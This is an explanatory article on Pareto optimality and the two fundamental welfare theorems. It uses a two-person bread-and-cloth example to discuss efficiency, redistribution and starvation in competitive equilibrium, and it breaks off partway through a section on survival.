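# Pareto optimality, the welfare theorems and the question of distribution

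## What does Pareto optimality say about a distribution?

Pareto optimality is the usual test in economics for whether a group is wasting anything it could use. An outcome passes when no available change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The test is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist, and is part of welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates outcomes. Economists apply it to markets, taxes and laws, and computer scientists apply it to AI systems that act for several people at once. It does not determine how much each person ends up with. An outcome can pass whether one person has everything or everybody has the same amount.

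### One hundred loaves

Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, have 100 loaves of bread to share. Each always wants more bread, and neither cares how much the other gets. An *allocation* specifies how much each person gets. For example, (70, 30) means 70 loaves for Ada and 30 for Ben. An allocation is feasible if the two numbers add up to 100 or less. The total can be less than 100 because Ada and Ben can let some of the bread go stale.

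A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Going from (49, 49) to (50, 50) is one, since both people gain a loaf. A feasible allocation is *Pareto optimal*, or *efficient*, if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The equal split (50, 50) is optimal, because neither person can gain a loaf unless the other loses one. The split (100, 0) is optimal too, because Ben can gain a loaf only if Ada loses one. The allocation (49, 49) is not optimal, because two loaves are unused.

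The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes. On a graph with Ada's bread on one axis and Ben's on the other, it is the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and the wasteful allocations lie below it.

The definition of Pareto optimality does not support reading "optimal" as "best", as many readers do. A 2015 post on Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics, is titled *The most misleading definition in economics*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls preferred the word "efficiency" because "optimality" suggests a broader concept than the one economists have in mind. Economists mean this narrower concept when they call competitive markets efficient.

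### A missing ranking is not a tie

Of the 5,151 feasible allocations of whole loaves, only the 101 that use up all the bread are optimal. An optimal allocation is not always a Pareto improvement on a wasteful one. For example, only (49, 51), (50, 50) and (51, 49) are Pareto improvements on (49, 49). The other 98 optimal allocations leave either Ada or Ben with fewer than 49 loaves, so a move from (49, 49) to any of them harms one person.

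The allocation (100, 0) is among those 98. Moving to it from (49, 49) would give Ada 51 more loaves but take all 49 of Ben's, and Ada would lose her 51 if they moved back. Neither move is a Pareto improvement, so the criterion does not rank the two allocations, even though (100, 0) is optimal and (49, 49) is not.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, in a lecture available from the Tanner Lectures (2024), called a ranking of this kind a "dominance partial ordering". Sen was comparing ways of living. One life has a higher standard of living than another if it contains more of some valued thing and no less of any other. Replacing the valued things with people gives the Pareto principle. Both rankings are partial because they leave many pairs unranked.

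Two allocations that the Pareto criterion does not rank, such as (100, 0) and (49, 49), are not necessarily equally good. Suppose that all unranked pairs were equally good. Then (49, 49) would be as good as (100, 0), and (100, 0) would be as good as (50, 50), because a move between the two allocations in either pair harms somebody. It would follow that (49, 49) is as good as (50, 50), which contradicts the fact that (50, 50) is a Pareto improvement on (49, 49) and therefore better.

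The Pareto criterion leaves (50, 50) and (100, 0) unranked, so someone who thinks (50, 50) is fairer can add a second principle that ranks it higher and still accept the criterion. If the criterion implied that the two were equally good, that person would have to reject it.

### Why the criterion cannot compare people

The definition uses only each person's ranking of the outcomes. Economists represent this ranking with a *utility*, a number that is higher for outcomes the person likes better. If u(x) is Ada's utility from allocation x and v(x) is Ben's, then a change from x to y is a Pareto improvement when u(y) ≥ u(x) and v(y) ≥ v(x), with at least one inequality strict.

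Replacing Ada's utility u with f(u), where f is any strictly increasing function, does not change which allocations are Pareto optimal. Because f is strictly increasing, f(u(y)) is at least f(u(x)) exactly when u(y) is at least u(x), and the same holds for strict inequalities. Every comparison in the definition therefore has the same result, so the same changes are Pareto improvements. This remains true if we also transform Ben's utility with a different strictly increasing function.

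The comparisons between Ada and Ben do change with the scale. Take the move from (100, 0) to (99, 1), in which Ada gives Ben one loaf. If utility equals the number of loaves, Ada loses 1 and Ben gains 1. If utility is the square root of the number of loaves, Ada loses about 0.05 and Ben gains 1. If it is the square of the number, Ada loses 199 and Ben still gains 1. All three scales represent the same preferences, since Ada and Ben each simply want more bread. Changing the scale can also change who counts as better off. If we add 1,000 to Ben's utility on the first scale, he counts as better off than Ada even when he has no bread. A test that gives the same result on all these scales cannot depend on whose gain is larger or on who is better off.

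The definition of Pareto optimality involves no comparison of Ada's total with Ben's, even though loaves can be counted. The number of loaves matters only through how each person ranks his or her own bread.

Ada and Ben are assumed to care only about their own bread. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, argues that this assumption is why Pareto improvements take no account of distribution. Dropping it changes which allocations are optimal, but the change does not always help. If Ada and Ben each cared only about being ahead of the other, any change that pleased one would displease the other, so every feasible allocation would be optimal, including the one in which they throw all the bread away. Markey-Towler also argues that, once people may care about anything in their society, practically every real state of affairs is Pareto optimal. That is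 true if every possible change would have at least one opponent, which is plausible for a country but much less so for two people with spare loaves.

### Why economists settled for so thin a test

The utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century to Arthur Pigou in the 1920s, judged outcomes by the sum of everybody's utility. This sum requires an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss. Pareto's criterion uses only each person's own ranking of the outcomes.

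Sen (1999) recounts in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, and others persuaded the profession that interpersonal comparisons of utility had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote in 1938. Without such comparisons, utilities cannot be added together, so there is no total to maximise. The Pareto criterion survived because a test of unanimity needs neither a measure of happiness nor a comparison between people, according to a column on Econlib, an online library of economics. From the 1940s, the "new welfare economics" used it as the one basic criterion of social improvement.

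Sen finds the direction of this reform odd. Critics attacked the utilitarians for comparing utility between people, rather than for looking only at the total and ignoring how it was spread. In doing so they discarded information that any judgement about distribution needs. The criterion that remained "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues".

Robbins's own position seems to have been milder than the lesson economists drew from it. Mises Wire, a publication of the Mises Institute, points out that he did not dismiss interpersonal comparisons as meaningless in his 1938 article. At the start of that article, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender", which fits this reading. Someone can doubt that a comparison is scientific and still make it, as when a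 parent gives the last slice to the hungrier child.

### Efficiency and justice

Sen (1970) wrote in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that a Pareto optimal society may still be "perfectly disgusting". In the loaves example, the allocation (100, 0) is Pareto optimal even if Ben, who gets no loaves, starves.

Rawls built an argument on the same observation in section 12 of *A Theory of Justice*. He considers the proposal that nobody need worry about distribution as long as a social system is efficient, so that all efficient arrangements are equally just. Rawls thinks nobody would accept this for goods shared among known individuals. If one person owns all the goods, the allocation is efficient, because the others have nothing to offer in exchange.

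Rawls then applies the test to institutions. An arrangement of rights and duties is efficient if no change in the rules would raise the prospects of a typical member of one class without lowering those of a typical member of another. Under certain conditions, he says, serfdom cannot be significantly reformed without a loss to the landowners, so it is efficient. Under the same conditions, it may be impossible to change a system of free labour without a loss to the free labourers, so that system may be efficient too. The two systems are surely not equally just. Efficiency alone is therefore not a conception of justice, and choosing among the efficient arrangements requires a further principle.

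Rawls's argument requires only that serfdom could be Pareto efficient, not that it ever was. A critic might answer that free labour produces more, so freed serfs could compensate the landowners and still be better off. Serfdom would then be inefficient, but its fault by the Pareto criterion would be the lost output, and the Pareto improvement would be for the serfs to buy their freedom. Most people who think serfdom unjust would think so whether or not the serfs could afford the price.

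Rawls treats efficiency as one standard among others but puts justice first, so he would generally prefer a just but inefficient arrangement to an efficient but unjust one. In the loaves example, someone with his priorities could choose (49, 49) over (100, 0) without violating the Pareto principle, because the principle does not rank that pair.

A society that makes every Pareto improvement it can find, instead of judging end states, can still become more and more unequal. Suppose ten new loaves arrive every day and all of them go to Ada, so that (100, 0) becomes (110, 0), then (120, 0), and so on. Every step is a Pareto improvement. Markey-Towler proves the general result that one person can grow richer without limit through Pareto improvements while everybody else gains nothing. If the first allocation was efficient and only new goods make further improvements possible, each later allocation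 is also efficient until more goods arrive.

If a society allowed only Pareto improvements, its starting point would also limit which allocations it could reach. From (49, 49), it could reach three optimal allocations. From (100, 0), it could make no changes without new bread, so Ben would still have nothing. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, objected to such a rule in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950). He wrote that there is no reason to consider only changes that injure nobody, unless the status quo is to be "sanctified on ethical grounds".

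Arrow's example was an excise tax, a tax on the sale of a particular good. Abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income could leave everybody better off. But many redistributions would do this, and they would divide the gain differently. Society has to choose one before it can act, and it needs a principle besides Pareto optimality to make that choice.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that nobody should expect it to settle such questions. *Equity and the Pareto Principle*, a 2023 article, reports this reply from one of its reviewers, who held that economists understand the Pareto principle as a principle of efficiency and don't treat it as a mandate for policy. The article expresses some doubt that economic rhetoric has always been this careful.

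For the narrower job, the criterion has the advantage of resting on few value judgements. Boadway and Bruce (1984) describe one version, that a state is better than another if every household prefers it, as a weak value judgement. Anyone who accepts it must hold that people's own preferences count and that unanimous agreement is decisive, but needs no view about who deserves what or how strongly anyone feels.

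The economist Gregory Mankiw asked "who could possibly object?" to changes that help some people and harm nobody. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) quotes the question and answers that endorsing the Pareto criterion is not value-neutral. Someone who cares about inequality for its own sake can object to the step from (100, 0) to (110, 0) because it widens the gap between Ada and Ben, even though Ben loses nothing.

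The criterion also rules out waste. In the loaves example, 5,050 of the 5,151 feasible allocations fail the test. If a further principle for choosing among allocations counts every Pareto improvement as a gain, its best allocation will be one of the remaining 101. Even a person who cares mostly about equality has no reason to choose (49, 49) when (50, 50) is available.

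## What do the two welfare theorems prove?

Economists who call competitive markets efficient are usually referring to the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. The first is that the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto optimal. The second, which needs stronger assumptions, is that a competitive market can produce any Pareto optimal outcome if wealth is first redistributed in the right way. Both theorems concern a mathematical model of a market, and neither depends on a view about who should have how much.

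### A market for bread and cloth

Ada and Ben had nothing to trade when bread was the only good. Now suppose there are 100 loaves of bread and 100 metres of cloth. A person's *endowment* is what they own before any trade. Ada's endowment is 100 loaves and 80 metres, or (100, 80), and Ben's is the remaining 20 metres, or (0, 20). Each person's utility is their number of loaves multiplied by their number of metres, so Ada starts with a utility of 8,000 and Ben, who has no bread, starts with 0.

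A *competitive equilibrium* consists of prices and trades at which everyone does the best they can at those prices and supply meets demand. To find it, let a metre of cloth cost 1 and a loaf of bread cost p. Each person's wealth is the value of their endowment, which is 100p + 80 for Ada and 20 for Ben. Someone with wealth w who spends s on bread gets s/p loaves and w − s metres of cloth, for a utility of s(w − s)/p. This is largest when s is half of w, so Ada and Ben each spend half their wealth on bread. Together they spend half of 100p + 100, or 50p + 50, and the available bread costs 100p. Demand equals supply when 50p + 50 = 100p, which gives p = 1.

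At equal prices Ada's wealth is 180. She sells 10 loaves, buys 10 metres of cloth and ends with (90, 90). Ben's wealth is 20, and he ends with (10, 10). Ada's utility rises from 8,000 to 8,100 and Ben's from 0 to 100. The two increases are equal only because of the scale chosen for utility. Both people prefer the new allocation, but Ben still has a ninth of what Ada has.

The calculation assumes that Ada and Ben take prices as given, which two people bargaining face to face would not do. Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, notes that in an economy with finitely many people, each person nearly always has some influence on prices. The assumption is more plausible with a million people who have Ada's endowment and a million who have Ben's, because each person's influence is then negligible. The amounts per person are the same.

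### The first theorem

The first theorem applies to a market that meets these conditions:

- Everybody takes prices as given.
- Everybody cares only about his or her own consumption.
- Every good that anybody cares about has a price.
- Nobody is ever completely satisfied.

The first welfare theorem proves that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal if the market meets certain conditions. One of these is *local nonsatiation*, which means that arbitrarily close to any combination of goods, or *bundle*, there is another that a person likes better. People who always want a little more of something meet this condition.

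The proof is short. Take an equilibrium, and suppose that some other allocation is a Pareto improvement on it.

1. Somebody is better off in the other allocation. That person's new bundle must cost more than his or her wealth. Otherwise the person could have bought it, and in equilibrium everybody buys the best bundle they can afford.
2. Everybody else is at least as well off as before. Each of their new bundles must cost at least as much as the person's wealth. If one cost less, a slightly better bundle close to it would also be affordable, and the person would have bought that instead.
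3. Add up the costs. At least one bundle costs more than its owner's wealth and none costs less, so all the bundles together cost more than everybody's wealth combined.
4. Everybody's wealth combined is the value of everything that exists. The other allocation therefore costs more than everything that exists, so it is not feasible.

Let p be the list of prices, eᵢ the endowment of person i and yᵢ that person's bundle in the other allocation. Steps 1 and 2 give p·yᵢ ≥ p·eᵢ for everybody, with strict inequality for at least one person. Summing over everyone gives p·Σyᵢ > p·Σeᵢ. If the other allocation used no more of any good than exists, and no price were negative, the left side could not exceed the right.

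The same steps apply to Ada and Ben. Ben prefers a bundle to (10, 10) only if its bread times its cloth exceeds 100, and at equal prices every such bundle costs more than 20. For example, (11, 11) costs 22 and (5, 21) costs 26. Any bundle that Ada likes at least as much as (90, 90) costs at least 180. Helping Ben without harming Ada would therefore require bundles that cost more than 200 in total, which is impossible because all the bread and cloth together is worth exactly 200. The same argument rules out helping Ada without harming Ben.

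Adding firms changes little. The entry *Welfare Economics* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (1987) gives a proof for an economy made up only of profit-maximising firms. Suppose another production plan yielded more of some good, or used less of one, without yielding less or using more of any other. At positive prices, that plan would be worth more in total. At least one firm would then earn a higher profit under it, contradicting the assumption that every firm was already maximising profit.

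### What the proof needs, and what it leaves out

Step 2 fails if people can be fully satisfied. Hammond shows that without local nonsatiation an equilibrium is only *weakly* efficient, meaning that no change would make everybody better off, but some change may still help one person without hurting the others. Suppose bread is the only good, and Ada owns 80 of the 100 loaves but has no use for more than 50. Keeping all 80 is as good for her as anything else she can do, so this is an equilibrium. Giving the 30 spare loaves to Ben would help him without hurting her.

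Step 1 assumes that a person can become better off only by getting a different bundle. This is false when people affect each other outside the market, for example through pollution. In the New Palgrave entry's example, smoke from one factory damages another factory downwind. The first factory's owner ignores the damage and so produces too much. The entry describes two remedies that keep the market. Arthur Pigou proposed a tax equal to the damage that each extra unit of output causes. Ronald Coase proposed clear legal rights over the air, so that the two owners can bargain. The theorem also assumes that buyers and sellers know what they are trading.

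The comparison in steps 3 and 4 works only if the totals are finite. Hammond mentions models with infinitely many generations in which a competitive equilibrium can be inefficient even though every good has a price. Suppose each generation lives for two periods and values a loaf in old age more than a loaf in youth. If every young generation gave a loaf to the old generation, the first old generation would gain a loaf. Every later generation would give up a loaf when young and get one back when old, which it prefers. Nobody would lose, because there is no last generation. Private trade cannot produce this arrangement, since the old will not be alive to repay the young.

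The theorem also applies only if a market reaches an equilibrium. It does not prove that an equilibrium exists or that a real market would reach one.

The proof doesn't depend on who owned what at the start, or on whether they made it, inherited it or stole it. Steps 1 and 2 compare each person's new bundle with that person's own wealth, whatever that is. Steps 3 and 4 use only the total, which is the same however people divide it. Hammond makes this explicit by proving his version of the theorem for markets after any set of transfers that take as much wealth from some people as they give to others. If Ben owned one metre of cloth and Ada owned everything else, the market would lead to (99.5, 99.5) for Ada and (0.5, 0.5) for Ben, and the same four steps would show that this is efficient.

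### Many efficient allocations

Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, gave a general way to find efficient allocations by fixing everyone's utility except one person's at chosen levels and then maximizing that person's utility. He derived the condition that any two goods must have the same *marginal rate of substitution* for everyone. This rate is the amount of one good that a person would just be willing to give up for a little more of the other. In an economy with production, it must also equal the rate at which producers can turn one good into the other.

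In the example, someone with b loaves and c metres would give up cloth for a little more bread at a rate of c/b metres per loaf. This rate is the same for Ada and Ben only if they hold bread and cloth in the same proportion. Since there are as many loaves as metres of cloth, each of them must have equal amounts of the two goods. The efficient allocations are therefore those in which Ada has (t, t) and Ben has (100 − t, 100 − t), for any t from 0 to 100. Under Lange's method, Ada gets (90, 90) if Ben's utility is held at 100 and (60, 60) if it is held at 1,600. Lange pointed out that the choice of level is arbitrary.

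Most allocations fail this test. The New Palgrave entry compares the economy to a dart board on which a random dart has zero chance of hitting an efficient allocation. In the example, the allocations that use everything fill a square on a graph of Ada's bread and Ada's cloth, and the efficient ones lie on its diagonal. A market that reliably ends on the diagonal avoids a lot of waste, but the diagonal includes the corner where Ben has everything and the corner where Ada does.

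According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, a history of the Paretian school of economics, Pareto congratulated himself on showing that competition leads to what he called a maximum. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected at the time that this was almost self-evident given Pareto's definition, and that the result might still be unsatisfactory from a social point of view.

Voluntary trade can reach only a short stretch of the diagonal. Ada already has a utility of 8,000 before she trades, so she will refuse any efficient allocation that gives her less than about 89.4 of each good. Ben can therefore get at most about 10.6 of each by voluntary trade, and the market gives him 10. He could end up with much more only if somebody first changed who owns what.

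### The second theorem

The second theorem is that every Pareto optimal allocation is a competitive equilibrium after suitable *lump-sum transfers*, which are taxes or payments that people cannot change by behaving differently. This holds as long as preferences are convex and everybody has more than the minimum possible wealth. If there are firms, their production possibilities must be convex too.

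Suppose a government wants Ada to have (60, 60) and Ben to have (40, 40). At equal prices these bundles cost 120 and 80. Ada's endowment is worth 180 and Ben's is worth 20, so the government must transfer 60 of wealth from Ada to Ben. It could take 30 loaves and 30 metres of cloth from Ada, which would leave her with (70, 50) and Ben with (30, 50). Ada would then sell Ben 10 loaves for 10 metres, and they would reach the intended allocation. The government could also take 60 metres of cloth and no bread. Ada would then sell 40 loaves for 40 metres, and the final allocation would be the same.

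| Wealth moved | Ada's and Ben's wealth | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from Ben to Ada | 200 and 0 | (100, 100) | (0, 0) |
| 10 from Ben to Ada | 190 and 10 | (95, 95) | (5, 5) |
| None | 180 and 20 | (90, 90) | (10, 10) |
| 60 from Ada to Ben | 120 and 80 | (60, 60) | (40, 40) |
| 80 from Ada to Ben | 100 and 100 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |

Prices stay equal in every row because Ada and Ben both spend half their wealth on bread, however much they have. In most economies rich and poor people buy different things, so a transfer would also change prices, and the government would have to account for the new prices when choosing the transfer.

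The theorem supports every row of the table equally, whether the transfer takes 60 from Ada or gives her half of what Ben owns. Moving 60 from Ada to Ben is not a Pareto improvement either, because it reduces Ada's utility from 8,100 to 3,600, less than half of what she would have if she never traded. Anybody who recommends that transfer needs a reason from outside the theorem.

Ada and Ben cannot avoid these transfers because their endowments are fixed. Actual transfers usually depend on something people can change, such as how much they earn, which makes lump-sum transfers hard to carry out.

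### Finding the prices

In the first theorem the prices are given. The proof of the second starts from an allocation and must establish that suitable prices exist. Hammond proves this geometrically, and the allocation of (60, 60) to Ada and (40, 40) to Ben illustrates the argument.

Any bundle that Ada prefers to (60, 60) and any bundle that Ben prefers to (40, 40) add up to enough bread and cloth to make both people better off. For example, (61, 61) and (41, 41) add up to (102, 102). Let Z be the set of all such totals. The actual total, (100, 100), is not in Z. If it were, the existing goods would be enough to make both people better off, and the allocation would not be efficient.

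Preferences are *convex* if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two. Ada's preferences are convex, so the set of bundles she prefers to (60, 60) contains the straight line between any two of its points. The same is true of Ben's set, and therefore of Z. By a standard theorem of geometry, we can draw a straight line through any point outside such a set so that the whole set lies on one side. Here the line through (100, 100) is the set of totals where bread plus cloth equals 200, and every point of Z lies above it. The slope of the line gives the prices. Moving along it exchanges one loaf for one metre, so a loaf costs the same as a metre of cloth. With more than two goods, the line becomes a plane or a *hyperplane*, so economists call this a separating hyperplane argument.

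Although the line concerns totals, it also implies a minimum cost for the bundles each person prefers. Suppose Ada preferred some bundle that cost only 119. Some bundles that Ben prefers to (40, 40) cost barely more than 80, for example 80.5. Together the two bundles would cost 199.5, so their total would be a point of Z below the line, which is impossible. So every bundle that Ada prefers costs at least 120, and by the same argument every bundle that Ben prefers costs at least 80.

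We still have to rule out that Ada prefers some bundle costing exactly 120, since she could afford it with her wealth of 120 and would buy it instead of (60, 60). If such a bundle existed, we could mix it with a tiny share of a cheaper one, such as no bread and no cloth. The mixture would cost slightly less than 120, and if the share were small enough, Ada would still prefer it to (60, 60) because her preferences are continuous. This contradicts the result that every bundle she prefers costs at least 120. So everything she prefers costs more than 120 and, by the same argument, everything Ben prefers costs more than 80. With wealth of 120 for Ada and 80 for Ben, neither can afford anything better than the intended bundle, and the two bundles add up to exactly what exists.

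### Why convexity matters

Without convexity, there may be efficient allocations that no prices can produce. Suppose Ada prefers a lot of one good to a moderate amount of both, so her utility is the square of her bread plus the square of her cloth. Ben always uses a loaf of bread with a metre of cloth, so his utility is the smaller of his two amounts. Each has 50 loaves and 50 metres.

This allocation is efficient because any change that does not harm Ben leaves him at least 50 of each good, and so leaves Ada at most 50 of each. But Ada would not choose (50, 50) in a market at any prices. At equal prices, she could trade her cloth for 50 more loaves, which would raise her utility from 5,000 to 10,000. If one good is cheaper than the other, she could get more than 100 units of it.

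The difficulty shrinks as the number of people grows. Suppose there are two people like Ada, two like Ben, and twice as much bread and cloth. If everybody has (50, 50), the two Adas can both gain by trading with each other. One takes all their bread and the other all their cloth, which gives each a utility of 10,000. The original allocation is therefore no longer efficient, so the theorem does not have to cover it. The new allocation is an equilibrium when bread and cloth have equal prices. Hammond reports that most of the standard theorems hold without convex preferences when there are so many people that each is negligible.

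Production raises a similar problem when making more lowers the cost per unit. Suppose a bridge costs 1,000 to build and each crossing adds no further cost. Any positive toll keeps away some people who would benefit from crossing, so efficiency requires a toll of zero. At that toll the builder loses 1,000, so no profit-maximising firm would build the bridge, even if it were worth far more than 1,000 to its users. A large population does not remove this problem if one bridge is enough for everybody.

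The first theorem needs no convexity assumption. Its proof compares costs and never has to find prices.

### Arrow's exceptional case

The last step of the second theorem's proof mixed Ada's bundle with a cheaper one. If no cheaper bundle exists, that step fails, and the theorem's conclusion is sometimes false too. Kenneth Arrow discovered the problem in 1951, and economists call it *Arrow's exceptional case*.

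Hammond illustrates it with a person whose utility is the amount of one good plus the square root of the amount of another. Suppose Ada's utility is her bread plus the square root of her cloth, and Ben cares only about cloth. Ada has all 100 loaves and Ben has all 100 metres of cloth. This allocation is efficient because Ben has no use for bread and Ada can gain only if Ben loses cloth.

If bread has a positive price, Ada will sell some. At equal prices, selling a hundredth of a loaf lowers her utility by 0.01, and the hundredth of a metre of cloth she buys with the money raises it by √0.01, or 0.1. Even if cloth costs a thousand times as much as bread, a small enough sale makes her better off. If bread is free, she will want more than the 100 loaves that exist, and if cloth is free, Ben will want an unlimited amount. So no prices make the allocation an equilibrium.

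The separating line still exists in this case, and it gives bread a price of zero. Everything Ada owns is then worthless, so her wealth is zero. No bundle costs less than zero, so there is no cheaper bundle to mix in.

Hammond describes the exceptions as mostly "oligarchic" allocations, in which some people are so well off that they would not benefit even from receiving everything the others consume. Ben is one of them because Ada's bread is useless to him. To exclude such cases, economists often assume that everyone's wealth is above the lowest amount possible at the prices in question. Another standard but separate condition in market theory is the *survival assumption* that everyone could stay alive without trading.

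The minimum-wealth condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the original example, moving wealth of 20 from Ben to Ada leaves Ben with none, so he has no bundle cheaper than (0, 0). At equal prices, (0, 0) is also the only bundle he can afford, and so the best one available to him. The allocation in which Ada has everything and Ben has nothing is therefore a competitive equilibrium too. Hammond proves that it is enough for a person to have a single cheapest bundle.

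### From Pareto to Debreu

Pareto stated the first theorem in his *Manual of Political Economy* in 1906. Many textbooks trace it back further, to Adam Smith's remark in 1776 that an "invisible hand" leads people who pursue their own gain to promote the public interest. The New Palgrave entry also finds the theorem's philosophy in this remark, but acknowledges that Smith never rigorously stated or proved any version of it. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, calls the attribution "a historical travesty". He argues that Smith praised competition because it made nations richer over time, and that the idea of perfect competition, in which no firm can influence prices, dates only from the French economist Augustin Cournot in 1838. Because the New Palgrave entry concedes that Smith did not prove the theorem, the remaining dispute is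 whether a general belief in competition counts as a forerunner of a theorem about efficiency.

Shortly after stating the first theorem, Pareto considered a collectivist society that wants its members to be as well off as possible. He separated the question of how to share goods among them from the question of how to organise production so that, given this sharing, they do as well as they can. His answer was to settle the distribution first and then either let people trade or have the state carry out a second distribution that follows the same rules as free competition. This is an informal version of the second theorem. His associate Enrico Barone developed the idea in a 1908 article about the ministry of production in a collectivist state.

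Economists outside Pareto's circle mostly ignored these results until the 1930s. In 1934 Abba Lerner, at the London School of Economics, restated the conditions for efficient exchange and production with diagrams. In 1942 Lange put Lerner's argument into calculus and divided welfare economics into two parts. The first contains everything that follows from the Pareto criterion. The second concerns the best distribution of income and requires a "social value function" to rank outcomes. Lange showed that the conditions for efficiency are the same in both parts, whichever function the community adopts. The familiar pairing of one theorem about markets with another about distribution goes back to Lange's paper.

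Lange showed that, at given prices, the utility levels he held fixed for people correspond to their money incomes, and that efficiency does not determine how incomes are distributed. He did not prove the second theorem in its modern form. In 1947 Paul Samuelson, who credited Abram Bergson with the main ideas, added that lump-sum taxes and payments could do all the redistributing. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow credited Bergson, Lange and Samuelson with the point that the Pareto criterion alone cannot guide policy.

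Arrow and the French economist Gérard Debreu independently published the modern proofs in 1951. They replaced Lange's calculus with separating lines and planes, because calculus gives the wrong conditions when somebody consumes none of a good and no conditions when preferences have kinks. Arrow's exceptional case is an example of the first problem, since Ada has no cloth. Debreu generalised the results in a 1954 paper, reprinted as *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (Debreu, 2013). He defined an equilibrium as a state in which no consumer can become better off without spending more and no producer can make a larger profit. That year he and Arrow also proved that a competitive equilibrium exists under certain assumptions. According to Blaug, the numbered names for the two theorems seem to come from a 1963 article by Arrow and had become standard by about 1970.

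Blaug traces the second theorem to a 1938 paper by the American economist Harold Hotelling on how public enterprises should set prices. Hotelling argued that a natural monopoly such as a railway should charge only the cost of serving one more customer, and that the state should cover the resulting loss with lump-sum taxes. The HET Website, by contrast, treats the theorem as central to Pareto and Barone's writing on socialist planning. The two accounts are compatible if Pareto and Barone supplied the idea of redistributing first and trading afterwards, and Hotelling supplied the kind of tax this requires.

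### Socialists and defenders of markets

Pareto's interest in a collectivist society had a substantive basis. The second theorem requires only that people and firms respond to prices. The firms and the market need not be private, and a state could set the prices.

Lange built a defence of socialism on this point. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that a socialist economy could not coordinate production, because nobody would have the necessary information. Lange answered that a Central Planning Board need only announce prices. The managers of state firms would then maximise profits at those prices, as capitalist managers do. Under the production version of the second theorem, every efficient production plan has prices at which each firm's part of the plan is its most profitable choice. The board could therefore bring about any efficient plan by announcing the right prices.

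The theorem only partly supports this reply. It proves that the right prices exist, but Mises had asked how anybody would find them. The proof derives the prices from a line drawn around everything that Ada and Ben would prefer to their intended bundles, so whoever draws the line must already know their preferences. A planning board could instead raise the price of any good that runs short and lower the price of any good that piles up, but the theorem doesn't show whether this would work in practice.

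Defenders of private markets have used the second welfare theorem to argue against state provision. Blaug quotes a textbook by Ross Starr that treats the theorem as a significant defence of the market. Starr argues that a government that wants to help the poor should redistribute income and let people buy their own housing, education and medical care. He calls providing these services directly "an unnecessary escape" from the market. In their graduate textbook, Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green also present the theorem as support for markets, even where distribution is the concern, though they concede that governments are unlikely to have the information the transfers require.

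Blaug dismisses this. He cites the economist William Baumol, who called the second theorem a "fairy tale", and suspects that economists keep teaching it because a mathematical proof makes the separation of efficiency from fairness look respectable. He adds that conservatives tend to think the theorems are close to reality, while liberals and radicals attack them. He cites no survey for this observation, and the second theorem's history does not fit it neatly, since Lange, a socialist, needed the theorem as much as Starr does.

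Starr's argument also depends on the transfers taking place. A government might stop building public housing, arguing that cash would help the poor more, and then never pay the cash. The second theorem would not support that policy, and in the example Ben would still have (10, 10).

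## How can an allocation in which people starve be Pareto optimal?

An allocation in which one person has all the bread and the other starves is Pareto optimal. In the standard theory of markets nobody starves, but only because of the survival assumption, that everybody could stay alive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, dropped this assumption. They found that people can starve in a competitive (or Walrasian) equilibrium, even though those without bread can work for it, and that the outcome is still efficient.

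### The survival assumption

Because trade is voluntary, nobody ends up with a bundle they like less than their endowment. So if everybody can survive without trade, everybody survives in every competitive equilibrium, however unequal the endowments are.

Coles and Hammond consider the assumption plainly false for almost every economy. Very few peasant societies are self-sufficient, and even in those that are, few individuals could live for long on their own. Most city dwellers have no farmland and sell their labour to buy food.

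Theorists made the assumption mainly to prove that an equilibrium exists. Hammond (1991), in *Irreducibility, Resource Relatedness and Survival in Equilibrium with Individual Non-convexities*, traces a strict version of it to the proofs of the 1950s, which required every person to be able to supply a little of every good. He points out that this is absurd, because building work in France and in Japan are different goods, so everybody would have to be able to do both at once. If goods also differ by date, everybody would have to be "both omnipresent and immortal".

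Without some such condition there may be no equilibrium. Border (2000), in *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium*, gives an example with two people. Ada owns one loaf and no cloth, and likes a loaf as much as a metre of cloth. Ben owns two loaves and one metre of cloth, and always uses one metre with each loaf. If both goods have a positive price, Ben wants to sell part of his spare loaf to buy more cloth, but he already owns the only metre. If either good is free, Ada wants an unlimited amount of it. So no prices make supply equal demand.

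In another of Border's examples, the only person in the economy needs at least one unit of food and owns none. The usual model includes only bundles on which a person can live, so this economy has no feasible allocation. An economist using that model cannot describe the person's death or ask whether it is efficient.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew attention to this gap in 1957. He suggested that one "hard-boiled" alternative was to assume that people with too few resources to live starve at once, and then ask when an equilibrium exists in which the others survive. Coles and Hammond, who quote the passage, found only three later papers that dropped the survival assumption, and all three looked for conditions under which everybody would survive anyway.

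Whether people can starve under perfect competition matters for policy. If they can, hunger is a much weaker argument for freer markets than it would be if people starved only because of monopolies, taxes and other departures from perfect competition. Coles and Hammond also wanted to correct what they saw as a common belief among economists, that the usual theorems stop applying when people are starving.

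### Survival as a good

In Coles and Hammond's model, people who get at least a subsistence amount of food survive and can work. People who get less die and supply no labour, but before they die they can rent out any land they own and eat what the rent buys. Everybody prefers living to dying, whatever else they get, and prefers more food to less whether they live or die.

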